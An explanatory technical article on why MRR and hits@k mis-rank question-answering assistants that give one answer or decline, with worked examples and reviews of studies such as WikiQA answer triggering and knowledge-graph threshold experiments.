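# Why MRR and hits@k mislead for assistants that give one answer or none, and what to measure instead

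## What MRR and hits@k measure, and what an answer-or-decline assistant does

A question-answering assistant takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer from some source, such as a company's manuals, a library of papers or a database of facts. Many of these assistants first find several candidate answers, say five, and rank them from most to least plausible. They then either show the user only the top candidate or decline, which means they return no answer.

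Researchers often measure the first stage with *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR) and *hits@k*. Both score the ordered list by the position of the first correct candidate, so a high score means that a correct candidate tends to rank near the top. Neither metric measures whether the one answer the user receives is right, or whether the system declines to answer when it has no good candidate.

### Scoring a ranked list

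The rank of a candidate is its position in the list, counting from 1. The *reciprocal rank* for a question is one divided by the rank of the first correct candidate, so a correct answer in first place earns 1, in second place 1/2, in third place 1/3. If the list contains no correct candidate, the reciprocal rank is zero, a case that *SeedER* (2026), a paper on searching databases of linked facts, writes as a rank of infinity. MRR is the mean over all the test questions. For n questions, with rᵢ as the rank of the first correct candidate for question i:

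MRR = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ) / n

Hits@k is the share of questions with a correct candidate among the first k:

hits@k = (number of questions with rᵢ ≤ k) / n

Suppose a museum tries out an assistant on three questions, and the assistant lists five candidates for each.

| Question | Rank of first correct candidate | Reciprocal rank | Correct in first 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the museum close on Sundays? | 1 | 1 | yes |
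| Who painted the portrait in the entrance hall? | 3 | 1/3 | yes |
| What was the building before 1900? | none of the five | 0 | no |

MRR is (1 + 1/3 + 0) / 3, or about 0.44. Hits@1 is 1/3 and hits@3 is 2/3. Hits@5 is also 2/3, because the third list has no correct candidate.

MRR and hits@k change differently when the correct candidate moves down the ranking. Eiter, Soldà and Xia (2026), in *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*, calculate that moving it from position i to position i + 1 lowers the question's reciprocal rank by 1/(i(i + 1)). A fall from first to second place therefore lowers the score by half a point, and a fall from ninth to tenth lowers it by about a hundredth. The question's hits@10 score stays at one for the first ten places and drops to zero at the eleventh.

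### Where the metrics come from

Reciprocal rank comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems. Diaz (2023), in *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation*, traces it to 1968, when Cooper proposed scoring a search by the position of the highest-ranked relevant item. Kantor and Voorhees later took the reciprocal of that position at the fifth Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), part of an evaluation series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They wanted changes near the top of the list to count for more, as they do for an impatient searcher looking for a single item.

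MRR reached question answering in 1999, at TREC-8. Voorhees and Tice, in *The TREC-8 Question Answering Track Evaluation*, describe that year's track as the first large-scale evaluation of systems that return answers instead of lists of documents. According to NIST's *Question Answering Track*, the task had 200 factual questions with short answers. For each question, a system returned a ranked list of up to five pairs, each with a document identifier and a string of text. The string could run to 50 bytes in one version of the task and 250 in the other, roughly a phrase or a short paragraph. The score was the mean reciprocal rank of the correct response. According to NIST's *Overview* of the 1999 track, the most accurate systems found a correct response for more than two thirds of the questions.

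Under the 1999 rules, all 200 questions were guaranteed to have an answer in the document collection, so a system could gain nothing by returning an empty list. The organisers dropped that guarantee in 2001.

Hits@k became common in a different field, knowledge graph completion. A *knowledge graph* is a database of facts stored as triples, such as (Bob, lives, London), in which a relation links two entities. These databases always have gaps, and completion means predicting the missing facts. In *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (2013), Bordes, Usunier and colleagues tested a method for this called TransE. They deleted the first entity from a true triple and put every entity in the database in its place in turn. The model scored each resulting triple, and they recorded the rank of the deleted entity. They then did the same with the last entity, and reported the mean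 of these ranks and hits@10.

On their main extract from Freebase, a large public knowledge graph, TransE had to rank 14,951 entities for each test question, and it put the right one in the top ten 47.1% of the time. That figure comes from what they called the *filtered* setting, in which they removed the other known true triples from the list before counting. They did this because many questions of this kind have several true answers (a city has many natives), and it would be unfair to mark a model down for ranking another true answer above the deleted one. *A survey of embedding models of entities and relationships* (2017) says researchers added MRR to the two original measures in later work. Eiter and colleagues still define both MRR and hits@k in 2026, with k usually set to 1, 3 or 10.

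As in TREC-8, every question in the knowledge graph test has a correct answer. Each question is a true fact with a piece removed, so the correct answer is always somewhere in the list. The metric is also an odd choice, because Bordes and colleagues wanted a tool that would complete knowledge bases by adding new facts automatically, with nobody there to look through ten candidates and pick one.

### The reader these metrics suit

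As a rule of thumb, Eiter and colleagues suggest hits@k when the person using the system can consider a short list of k answers, and MRR when inspecting each answer takes effort. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) uses a modified MRR for tools that show people the evidence for or against a claim, because the aim is to minimise the number of sentences a person has to read. A score of 0.5 means the reader got through one sentence more than necessary, since 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. For an ordinary list, the same calculation gives the number of wrong items a reader passes over before reaching the first right one.

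On this account, the harm from a wrong item is the time it takes to read and dismiss it. This describes web search fairly well. Someone looking for a clinic's opening hours clicks the first result, notices that it is for a clinic in another town, and tries the second. But this works only if the second result is on the screen and the searcher can tell that the first was wrong.

Diaz identifies another way in which reciprocal rank gives an optimistic score. People who type the same query may want one relevant item, several, or all of them, and reciprocal rank gives the score for the user who is easiest to satisfy. Diaz calls this best-case evaluation and likens it to risk-seeking decision-making. The risk here is about which user turns up, not about the harm a wrong answer might do, which the metric doesn't measure.

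### One answer or none

An answer-or-decline assistant picks its best candidate and gives it a numerical *confidence score*. If the score is at or above a *threshold*, the user gets the answer; otherwise, the assistant declines. Researchers also use "abstain", "reject" and "not respond" for declining.

In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this design selective answering when it is built around a large language model. Developers can get the score by asking the model how sure it is, by sampling several answers to the same question and measuring how far they agree, or by training a small separate predictor on the model's internal activity. Raising the threshold makes the assistant decline more often without changing the model. The main alternative is to train the model to decline, but then how often it answers is fixed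 once training ends.

An assistant may have a threshold for declining that never takes effect. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot, described in *Unjamming Deferrals*, that answers students' questions about postponing university exams. The program compares each question with stored passages of policy text, discards those with a similarity below 0.3, and passes the best six to a language model, which writes one reply. If no passage survives, the student should get a standard refusal. The score rates the passages rather than the finished answer, which is a common shortcut. The lowest similarity observed in their tests was 0.505, so every question that reached the search retrieved six passages, and the similarity check never stopped one. A separate filter that checks for suspicious wording before the search blocked four hostile prompts.

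So the evaluator has to count what comes out. Call a question *answerable* if the given source contains a correct answer to it, and *unanswerable* if it does not. Five outcomes are then possible, which the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) labels N1 to N5:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | N1 | N2 | N3 |
| Unanswerable question | impossible | N4 | N5 |

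Any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong, however plausible it sounds. (The survey draws its rows a little more broadly, by whether the system ought to abstain, which takes in harmful requests too.)

Two numbers summarise the table. *Coverage* is the share of all questions that the system answers:

coverage = (N1 + N2 + N4) / (N1 + N2 + N3 + N4 + N5)

*Precision on answered questions* is the share of the given answers that are correct. The survey calls it reliable accuracy:

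precision on answered questions = N1 / (N1 + N2 + N4)

One minus this precision is the *selective risk*, the error rate among the answers that users receive.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, of which 80 are answerable. The system answers 54 of the 80 correctly and 6 wrongly, and declines 20. It declines 15 of the 20 unanswerable questions and answers the other 5. It has answered 65 questions in total, so coverage is 65% and precision is 54/65, or 83%. If the test contained only the answerable questions, the same system with the same threshold would have a precision of 54/60, or 90%.

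Precision and the share of questions answered mean little without each other. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and a second that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has higher precision, but it correctly answers fewer than 5 questions in 100, while the second correctly answers 72. Scores for declining can be misleading in the same way. *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature* (2026), which tests retrieval from physics papers, reports hits@5 and MRR for the retrieved passages. It separately reports the share of unsupported questions on which the model correctly abstains, N5/(N4 + N5). This share is useful, but an assistant that declined every question would score 100%.

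The hardest cell to judge is N3, the answerable questions that the system declined. *Know Your Limits* treats all of these refusals as over-caution. Zhang and colleagues look at the answer the system withheld. If it was wrong, they count declining as the right decision, even though the source contained a correct answer that a better system would have found. Their approach is more useful for judging the decision to decline because it separates poor answering from poor self-assessment, but it requires access to the withheld answers. A customer testing a finished product sees only the refusal, so they can only count N3 as a whole.

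### "There is no answer" and "I don't know"

An assistant that gives no answer may be telling the user either that the source contains no answer or that the system has not found one reliable enough to give. The first is a claim about the source, and it can be false. If the university's rules do cover students who miss an exam because of a funeral, an assistant that replies "there is no rule on this" is wrong, and the student may stop looking. "I don't know" would have been unhelpful, but the student would still have had a reason to ask at the office.

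When TREC stopped guaranteeing that the document collection contained an answer to each question, systems could return the string "NIL" to indicate that no answer was present, as NIST's *Overview* of the 2001 track explains. NIL is a convenient name for any explicit response of this kind. The track's organisers treated recognising that the collection has no answer as a different task from recognising that the system does not know the answer. To gather data on the second task, they asked each system to name one final answer from its list or to write "UNSURE". They got too little data to analyse because more than half of the systems never answered "UNSURE".

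Current benchmarks often merge the two. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether language models abstain on questions they should not answer directly, using another language model as the judge. The judge is instructed to count "I don't know" and "I am not sure" as abstentions and, on unanswerable questions, to accept either a reply that the answer is unknown or a reply that it is outside the model's knowledge. This is enough to detect whether a model made something up, but not to measure how often it wrongly says that no answer exists. In the five-outcome table, such a reply to an answerable question would be counted in N3 with the harmless-looking declines unless the evaluator recorded it separately as a false statement.

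A low confidence score on its own justifies an assistant in saying "I don't know", but not "no such rule exists". The score may be low because the source has no answer or because the search missed the right page, and it doesn't distinguish between the two.

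## Checking whether a ranking metric can see the decision to decline

MRR and hits@k can wrongly rank one assistant above another that gives its users far fewer wrong answers. Four faults can cause this. The metrics don't measure how a system handles questions that have no answer. They give credit for correct candidates that the user never sees. Wrong answers and refusals both score zero. And the metrics depend only on the order of the candidates, whereas the decision to decline depends on the top candidate's score.

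### Two systems, A and B

Suppose a company tests two assistants, A and B, on the same 100 questions about its manuals. The manuals answer 70 of the questions and are silent on the other 30. Each system lists three candidates per question. On the 70 answerable questions, the first correct candidate stands here:

| Rank of first correct candidate | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 42 |
| 2 | 21 | 7 |
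| not in the list | 7 | 21 |

A's MRR is (42 + 21/2) / 70 = 0.75, and B's is (42 + 7/2) / 70 = 0.65. Hits@3 is 63/70 = 0.90 for A and 49/70 = 0.70 for B. The company would buy A on either metric.

Users see only the top candidate or a refusal. A's confidence scores are no higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and it answers every question. B's scores tend to be higher when its top candidate is correct, and it declines half of the questions.

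| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 42 | 40 |
| Wrong answer to an answerable question | 28 | 6 |
| Answer to an unanswerable question (always wrong) | 30 | 4 |
| Declined, answerable | 0 | 24 |
| Declined, unanswerable | 0 | 26 |
| Precision on answered questions | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Without its threshold, B would also have given 42 correct answers and 58 wrong ones. The threshold withheld 2 correct answers and 48 wrong ones. But if A used a threshold to decline half of its questions, about 42% of its remaining answers would still be right, because its scores are unrelated to correctness.

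A gives two more correct answers than B but 48 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than a twenty-fourth as much harm as a correct one does good. These numbers are invented, but researchers have used knowledge graph models to examine how often real systems swap ranks like this.

### Questions without an answer

Evaluators who use ranking metrics usually remove unanswerable questions beforehand. TREC did so in its first years. QASent, which was built from TREC questions and became the standard test set for choosing answer sentences, also excludes them.

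The alternative is to keep these questions and score them zero, which is how *Text-based Question Answering from Information Retrieval and Deep Neural Network Perspectives* (2020), a survey, defines reciprocal rank when no correct answer exists. Under the formulas in *SeedER*, these questions also score zero for hits, because a hit requires the returned list to overlap with the set of correct answers, which is empty. Recall, the share of the correct answers that the system found, is undefined because it divides by the number of correct answers.

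Scoring the 30 questions as zero instead of dropping them adds no information. The extra zeros multiply every system's score by 70/100, so A's MRR falls from 0.75 to 0.525 and B's from 0.65 to 0.455, and A stays ahead by the same ratio. A invented an answer to all 30 questions and B to only 4, but this difference doesn't affect MRR under either way of scoring.

Adding unanswerable questions to a test isn't enough if the metric stays the same. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), which describes a project to adapt search and answering models to Greek, observes that most benchmarks for assistants that answer from retrieved text score only how well a system answers answerable questions. Such benchmarks cannot detect a model that confidently makes up an answer when the retrieved text doesn't contain one.

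### Credit for answers the user never sees

A's entire lead comes from candidates ranked second, which users of A and B never see. A's 21 second-placed candidates add 10.5 points of reciprocal rank, and B's 7 add 3.5. Dividing the 7-point difference by 70 questions gives A's lead of 0.10 on MRR. Hits@3 gives full credit for second place, so on that metric the lead doubles to 0.20.

A system that always ranks the right answer second has an MRR of 0.5 and a hits@3 of 1.0, even though every answer it shows is wrong. A system that ranks the right answer first for 45% of questions and misses it entirely for the rest scores 0.45 on both metrics.

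Hits@1 removes this problem. A and B both score 0.60, as they should, because their top candidates are equally good. When a system returns only one answer, its reciprocal rank is either 1 or 0, so MRR, hits@1 and plain accuracy (the share of questions that receive a correct answer) are equal. Replacing MRR with accuracy therefore stops rewarding systems for unseen candidates. But accuracy still doesn't usefully measure how a system handles unanswerable questions, and it scores refusals and wrong answers the same.

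### The same zero for a wrong answer and a refusal

A refusal contains no correct candidate, so it scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Measured on what users received, A's accuracy is 42/100 and B's is 40/100. A is ahead again, even though it gave 58 wrong answers and B gave 10.

Declining can never raise a score like this, because a refusal always gets 0 and the withheld answer would have gotten either 0 or 1. A team that tunes its threshold for accuracy will end up with a system that answers everything.

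In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) gave three language models the same passages from one search system and asked them 10,000 questions that people had typed into Google. They told the models to reply "I don't know" when they could not answer. All three models got about 24% of the questions right, but they differed greatly in how often they declined the rest or answered them wrongly. The last two columns below follow from the published shares of correct answers and refusals.

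| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Precision on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 23.9% | 2.8% | 73.3% | 25% |
| Gemma3 12B | 24.2% | 25.6% | 50.2% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 24.3% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 38% |

The three models shared a search system, so any metric applied to the retrieved passages would be identical for all of them. Their accuracy is also nearly identical, but a user of Apertus would receive almost twice as many wrong answers as a user of Qwen. The wrong-answer figures are probably somewhat too high, because von Däniken and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer, so correct answers worded differently counted as wrong.

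To fix this, they propose a score called policy adherence. A model succeeds if it declines when the search has missed the necessary passage, or answers correctly when the search has found it. The score separates the models clearly, at 0.164, 0.414 and 0.496. It also counts a correct answer as a failure if the search missed the passage, so it is better suited to assistants that must stick to their documents than to those that only have to be right.

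Leidner's *Question Answering over Unstructured Data without Domain Restrictions* describes an early example of this problem. Leidner built a small system for the TREC-8 questions, then added a filter that removed candidates of the wrong type, such as a place name in reply to a "when" question. MRR fell from 0.463 to 0.425, but "lenient" MRR, which leaves out questions for which the system returned nothing, rose from 0.764 to 0.773. The filter had removed some right answers along with the wrong ones, and whether it counts as an improvement depends on which score is used.

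Lenient MRR has the opposite weakness. A system that answered one easy question correctly and declined the other 199 would score a perfect 1. The rise of 0.009 is tiny for a test of 200 questions, but the example shows how a team following MRR alone would have removed the filter without asking how many wrong answers it had stopped.

### Order within a question, and confidence across questions

The last fault would remain even if every question had an answer and the evaluator looked only at the top-ranked candidate. Ranks depend on the order of the scores, while the decision to answer depends on whether the top score reaches a threshold. Changing the scores can therefore reverse every decision to answer or decline and leave every ranking unchanged.

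Suppose the candidates for one question have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, and g is a strictly increasing function, meaning that a larger input always gives a larger output. The proof takes two lines:

1. sᵢ > sⱼ exactly when g(sᵢ) > g(sⱼ), so every candidate keeps its rank, and reciprocal rank and hits@k stay the same.
2. If s is the top score and t the threshold, the increasing function g(x) = x + 2(t − s) moves the top score to 2t − s, which is below t if s was above it, and above t if s was below it.

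Cheng (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking*, states the first line as a proposition and draws the conclusion that absolute scores have no meaning for a ranking except through the order they produce. The second line is ordinary arithmetic. With t = 0.5 and a top score of 0.8, for instance, it subtracts 0.6 from every candidate, and the top score becomes 0.2. (If the scores have to stay between 0 and 1, raising them all to a suitable power does the same job.)

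We can apply this to B, with a separate shift for each of the 100 questions. B then declines the 50 questions it used to answer and answers the 50 it used to decline. It gives 2 correct answers and 48 wrong ones, so its precision falls from 0.80 to 0.04, but its MRR stays at 0.65.

The shift has to differ from question to question, because applying the same increasing function to all the scores and the threshold leaves every decision unchanged. The decision to decline depends on whether one question's top score is higher than another's, and neither MRR nor hits@k compares scores across questions.

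Systems trained to rank often have this weakness, because their training rewards only the right order within each list. Bajger, Dusek and colleagues (2026) work on product search at the online marketplace Allegro. In *MLPlatt*, they explain that the scores of such a ranker have meaning only relative to other scores in the same listing. They trained a second model to turn the scores into probabilities that a shopper will click. This model uses facts that are the same for every item in a listing, such as the search phrase and the shopper's device, so it can raise all the scores in one listing and lower all those in another.

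A simpler method, which applied one curve to every listing, predicted click rates that differed from actual ones by 0.0277 on average. The new model cut this difference to 0.0021. The ranking metric, which rewards relevant items near the top, was 0.5082 with both methods. A threshold on the new model's probabilities would work much better, but the ranking metric doesn't reflect that improvement.

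Accurate confidence scores don't ensure a good ranking either. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) studies language models that score several responses so that a program can pick the best. It proves that rescaling the scores with an increasing function can make their level more accurate but cannot change which response comes first, apart from ties. A system that ranks the wrong response first therefore needs a better ranker.

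The proof suggests a quick check for any metric a team is considering. The team adds a different random number to each question's scores, keeps the threshold fixed, and recalculates the metric. If the metric never changes, it cannot measure the decision to decline. In a second check, the team turns half of the wrong answers into refusals. Accuracy calculated on what users receive passes the first check but fails the second, because it doesn't change when a wrong answer becomes a refusal. Precision on answered questions changes in both checks.

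Ranking quality and confidence can still be related in practice. *Towards Trustworthy Reranking* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Faysse and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 ranking models on six datasets and let each model withhold its list when its confidence was low. It scored the withholding on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 100 means the model always withheld its worst lists first. Models that ranked better also tended to withhold better, with a correlation of 0.73 across all models and datasets.

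This is evidence that a team choosing by ranking quality will often get better confidence too. But within single datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.94. The test also included models running in languages they weren't trained on, so part of the correlation may come from the difference between models that work and models that barely do, whereas teams usually choose between models that all work.

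In the same experiments, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues calculated confidence from the ranking scores in several ways. The choice of method greatly changed the results but left the ranked lists and every ranking metric the same. On a dataset of scientific papers, using the gap between the two highest scores gave an average result of 4.7 out of 100, while a simple formula fitted to all ten candidates' scores gave 65.4.

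### WikiQA and answer triggering

The clearest early demonstration with real questions is *WIKIQA* (Yang, Yih and Meek, 2015), which paired each of 3,047 questions from Bing's search logs with the opening section of a Wikipedia page that users had clicked on. For each question, three paid workers judged whether the section answered it and, if so, which sentences did.

No sentence was correct for 1,805 of the 3,047 questions (59%). Yang and colleagues had chosen pages that people visited after typing the question, so this was a fairly favourable case for finding an answer. They used the term *answer triggering* for the task of deciding whether any candidate is correct and, if one is, returning it.

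To report MRR, they had to remove the 1,805 questions. On the answerable questions that remained in the test set, their best system, a small neural network combined with counts of matching words, had an MRR of 0.67. For answer triggering they kept every question and looked only at the sentence with the highest score. If that score was above a threshold, the system gave the sentence as its answer. They reported precision on answered questions and two further measures, also at the level of the question:

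recall = correct answers / answerable questions

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is an average of precision and recall that stays low if either is low. It simplifies to 2 × correct answers / (questions answered + answerable questions). A scores 84/170, or 0.49, and B scores 80/120, or 0.67, so B ranks first on question-level F1.

Of the 633 questions in the WikiQA test set, 243 were answerable. The system with the MRR of 0.67 had a precision of 26%, so about three in four of its answers were wrong. Yang and colleagues then gave the system extra information about each question. The counts in this table follow from their percentages.

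| System | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ranking system | 345 | 90 | 255 | 26.09 | 37.04 | 30.61 |
| with question length | 329 | 92 | 237 | 27.96 | 37.86 | 32.17 |
| with question type | 291 | 81 | 210 | 27.84 | 33.33 | 30.34 |

Adding question length as a feature raised F1 from 30.61 to 32.17, but as Yang and colleagues point out, it cannot affect MRR. A question has the same length whichever candidate the system is scoring, so the feature raises or lowers the scores of all its candidates together. This is an example, from a working system, of the shift in the proof. A team watching only MRR would have seen no reason to try the feature. The improvement was modest, with two more correct answers and 18 fewer wrong ones, and a later system did slightly worse with the feature than without it.

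Adding question type (whether the question asks for a person, a place, a number and so on) removed 45 wrong answers but also 9 correct ones, and F1 went down. Many companies would welcome that trade-off, but F1 has no setting for how harmful a wrong answer is.

Li and Wu (2017), in *Hierarchical Gated Recurrent Neural Tensor Network for Answer Triggering*, give two examples from WikiQA that show how MRR ignores the scores behind a ranking. They compared a model that scored each sentence separately with one that also considered the neighbouring sentences. One question asked what Korean money is called. Both models ranked the three candidate sentences in the same order, with the correct one at the top, but the first model scored it 0.24 and the second scored it 0.49. The other question asked where to write to Mother Angelica, an American nun, and none of the five candidate sentences contained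 an address. The first model gave one of them 0.30, while the second gave none of them more than 0.06.

The first model was more confident in a wrong sentence than in a right one, so no threshold would let it answer the question about money and decline the one about the nun. For the second model, any threshold between 0.06 and 0.49 would work. MRR gives both models a perfect score on the money question and leaves out the nun question.

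Considering the neighbouring sentences and comparing them with the question more elaborately raised F1 over the whole test set from 30.5 to 42.6. Li and Wu also tried two models with excellent published MRR scores, which reached an F1 of only about 32 and 33. This supports the view that good rankers can be poor at declining, although Li and Wu could not fully reproduce the published ranking results, so their versions may have been weaker than the originals.

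Until then, most teams had trained a model to rank and chosen a threshold afterwards. Zhao, Su and colleagues (2017), in *An End-to-End Deep Framework for Answer Triggering*, trained one model for both jobs. They fixed the threshold at 0.5 and penalised the model during training if:

- the top score for an unanswerable question was not safely below 0.5;
- the best correct candidate for an answerable question was not safely above 0.5;
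- a wrong candidate scored higher than the best correct one, or came close to it.

Only the last of these penalties concerns the order of the candidates. Zhao and colleagues raised F1 to 43.27, from 36.65 for the best earlier system in their comparison and 32.17 for Yang and colleagues. Part of the gain came from a better network, since their training method reached an F1 of 35.03 with the older one.

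The new system had a higher F1 but also gave more wrong answers. For every 100 answerable questions in the test, its precision and recall imply about 61 correct answers and 121 wrong ones. The system with question length gave about 38 correct and 98 wrong. These models are tiny by current standards, so their scores are a poor guide to what is possible now, but F1 can rise along with the number of wrong answers whatever the model's size.

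### Where ranking metrics are the right choice

MRR and hits@k suit a person who inspects a shortlist. They also suit a *reader*, a language model that writes an answer from several retrieved passages.

For these uses, A might be the better system. Its lists contain a correct candidate for 63 questions, and B's for only 49. If the company added a reader that always picked the correct candidate when there was one, A could reach 63 correct answers and B only 49. The reader would still need a way to recognise the 30 questions with no answer.

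Hits@k therefore sets a ceiling for the next stage, which helps developers find which part of a system is failing. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *Evaluating AST-Derived Knowledge Graph Retrieval for AIOps Incident Diagnosis in Apache Kafka*, studied a tool that helps engineers find the cause of software failures. They wrote or collected 315 descriptions of incidents, each with one line of source code that the search should find. An ordinary search put that line among its first 20 results for 301 of them. Reordering those results could not have recovered the other 14, which would have required a better search.

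They also tested HippoRAG, a published method that builds a graph from the text and searches the graph. It had the right line in its first 20 results for 31% of the incidents, compared with 80% for the plain search method underneath it. Measuring only the final diagnosis would have shown that it was poor, but not why. Hits@20 shows that the fault is in the retrieval step, and it can be measured before anyone has written a reader.

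But a better search score does not guarantee a better answer. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested three reader models on passages from three kinds of search, using questions that require facts from more than one page. One reader did best with search that matches words, another with search that matches meaning, and the third with a mixture of the two. A team that chooses its search system by coverage alone, without testing it with the reader it plans to use, could easily choose the wrong one.

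Hits@k limits how many correct answers an assistant can base on its source, but an assistant can also answer correctly without that support. In the experiment by von Däniken and colleagues with the Google questions, the search often missed the passage that contained the answer. When the models answered anyway, they were right between 16% and 26% of the time, perhaps from memory or from a clue in another passage. When the search found the passage, they were right between 40% and 49% of the time. A model's total of correct answers may therefore fall well short of the limit, or occasionally exceed it because of unsupported answers.

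## Re-scoring knowledge graph models to see whether the order changes

Researchers can check how often MRR puts real systems in the wrong order by taking models that already have an MRR, giving each one a threshold for accepting or rejecting candidates, and comparing the MRR order with the order when those decisions are scored. Knowledge graph models suit this test because they score every possible answer. Unlike A and B, they may accept several candidates for one question, and rejecting them all counts as declining to answer.

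Speranskaya, Schmitt and Roth (2020) tested eight models this way in *Ranking vs. Classifying*. In their published scores, 17 of the 25 pairs of models with different MRRs reverse order when each model has a single threshold, and 10 do when each model has a separate threshold for every relation, such as "profession" or "capital".

### Turning facts into questions, some without an answer

Speranskaya and colleagues built a data set called FB14k-QAQ from FB15k-237, a widely used extract of Freebase:

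1. They picked 1,000 of the 14,541 entities at random for removal.
2. They trained the models only on facts that mention none of these entities.
3. They took the facts normally held back for testing, plus the training facts that mention one removed entity, and turned them into questions by blanking out an entity. Facts that gave the same question became one question with a set of answers.
4. They deleted the removed entities from the answer sets.

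If Paris were among the removed entities, "What is the capital of France?" would still make sense but would have no answer in the graph. Speranskaya and colleagues also generated nonsense questions that break Freebase's type rules, such as "What is the capital of Albert Einstein?"

| Type of question | Number | Used for MRR? |
|---|---|---|
| All answers kept | 24,466 | yes |
| Some answers removed | 8,099 | yes |
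| All answers removed | 15,721 | no |
| Nonsense | 16,844 | no |

Half of the questions have no correct candidate to rank, so Speranskaya and colleagues left them out of the MRR calculation. They combined each remaining question with each of its answers to recreate single facts, then ranked those in the usual way.

### Choosing thresholds and scoring the accepted answers

Half of the questions were used to choose the thresholds and the other half to test them. A global threshold is one number for the whole model. Setting a threshold for each relation and direction takes 474 numbers, two for each of the 237 relations, because "Where was she born?" and "Who was born there?" are different questions. Trying every combination would take too long, so a simple search starts with all of them at 0.5. It goes through the relations from most to least frequent, tries seven values between 0 and 1 for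 each threshold, and keeps a value if it raises F1. It then repeats the pass once.

F1 combines precision and recall as before, but the counts now cover every accepted candidate instead of only the top one:

precision = correct answers accepted / all answers accepted

recall = correct answers accepted / all correct answers

The counts cover all questions together, so accepting any answer to an unanswerable question lowers precision. Answers the model saw in training count as neither correct nor incorrect.

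One test question asks for the professions of Thomas Lennon. Leaving out those seen in training, the correct answers are screenwriter, film producer and comedian, and a neural network called ConvE ranks these three above every wrong answer. With a single threshold for all relations, ConvE accepts only screenwriter and film producer, so precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.80. With its threshold for this relation, it also accepts comedian and one wrong answer, musician, so precision is 3/4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.86. Neither threshold gives exactly the right set, even though the ranking is perfect.

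### Which models change places

The number after each model's name is the length of its entity vectors. The model's place in the order is in brackets.

| Model | MRR | F1, global threshold | F1, threshold per relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvE 128 | 0.321 (1) | 0.134 (3) | 0.204 (1) |
| ComplEx 128 | 0.293 (2=) | 0.021 (7) | 0.190 (2) |
| ComplEx 64 | 0.293 (2=) | 0.009 (8) | 0.181 (5) |
| TransE 128 | 0.293 (2=) | 0.108 (6) | 0.159 (8) |
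| TransE 64 | 0.283 (5) | 0.111 (5) | 0.161 (7) |
| DistMult 64 | 0.266 (6) | 0.159 (1) | 0.184 (4) |
| ConvE 64 | 0.263 (7) | 0.157 (2) | 0.189 (3) |
| DistMult 128 | 0.221 (8) | 0.133 (4) | 0.163 (6) |

When the models are ranked by F1 with one global threshold, DistMult 64 and ConvE 64 overtake all five models that beat them on MRR, and both ComplEx models drop to the bottom. With a separate threshold for each relation, ComplEx 128 returns to second place and TransE 128 falls to last. ConvE 128 ranks first on both MRR and F1 with per-relation thresholds, so a team willing to tune 474 thresholds would have picked the right model by MRR.

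Some of these swaps may be noise, because each model has only one published score and several gaps are tiny. DistMult 64's F1 fell from 0.210 on the questions used to tune its separate thresholds to 0.184 on the test questions, a bigger drop than the gap between second and fifth place.

The scores are also low. Even ConvE 128 with separate thresholds has a precision of 0.167, so about five in six of the answers it accepts count as wrong. Some of those answers are probably true. *Approximate Answering of Graph Queries* (Cochez, Alivanistos and colleagues, 2023), an overview of methods for querying incomplete graphs, points out that precision and recall penalise a correct answer if the graph doesn't contain it. This could also change the order if some models find more of these missing facts than others.

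### What causes the reordering

Unanswerable questions explain little of the change in order directly. Speranskaya and colleagues also report F1 for only the questions that kept all their answers. On these, as many pairs of models change places as on the full test: 17 with a global threshold and 10 with separate ones. (The 17 uses a corrected F1 for DistMult 128, whose published value doesn't match its precision and recall. With the published value, the count is 19.) The thresholds were those used for the full test, so the unanswerable questions may still have had an indirect effect.

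The unanswerable questions do lower the scores. ComplEx 128 with a global threshold has a precision of 0.384 on the questions that kept all their answers. Adding the nonsense questions cuts this to 0.009, which means the model accepts about 40 times as many candidates for the nonsense questions as for the real ones.

Setting a separate threshold for each relation prevents most of the damage, so the nonsense questions lower the precision of ComplEx 128 only from 0.282 to 0.225. But a threshold can be too strict. One nonsense question asks which places use Meryl Streep as their currency, and ComplEx 128 ended up with a threshold of 1.0 for this relation. No score can exceed 1.0, so the model also rejects every candidate for sensible questions about currency.

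Replacing the global threshold with a separate one for each relation puts eight pairs of models back in their MRR order and reverses one new pair, so thresholds that don't transfer across relations account for a good part of the reordering. Of the 10 pairs still out of MRR order, seven include a TransE model, so the remaining reordering is mostly due to a weakness of TransE.

The effect of questions with several answers on the swaps is harder to measure, because the published results don't separate questions by their number of answers. In this MRR calculation, correct answers lower each other's ranks, because the filter removes only facts found in the training data. ConvE's perfect ranking for Thomas Lennon therefore scores (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or 0.61, instead of 1. F1 has no such penalty, but it requires the model to find every answer, which an assistant that shows only one doesn't need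 to do.

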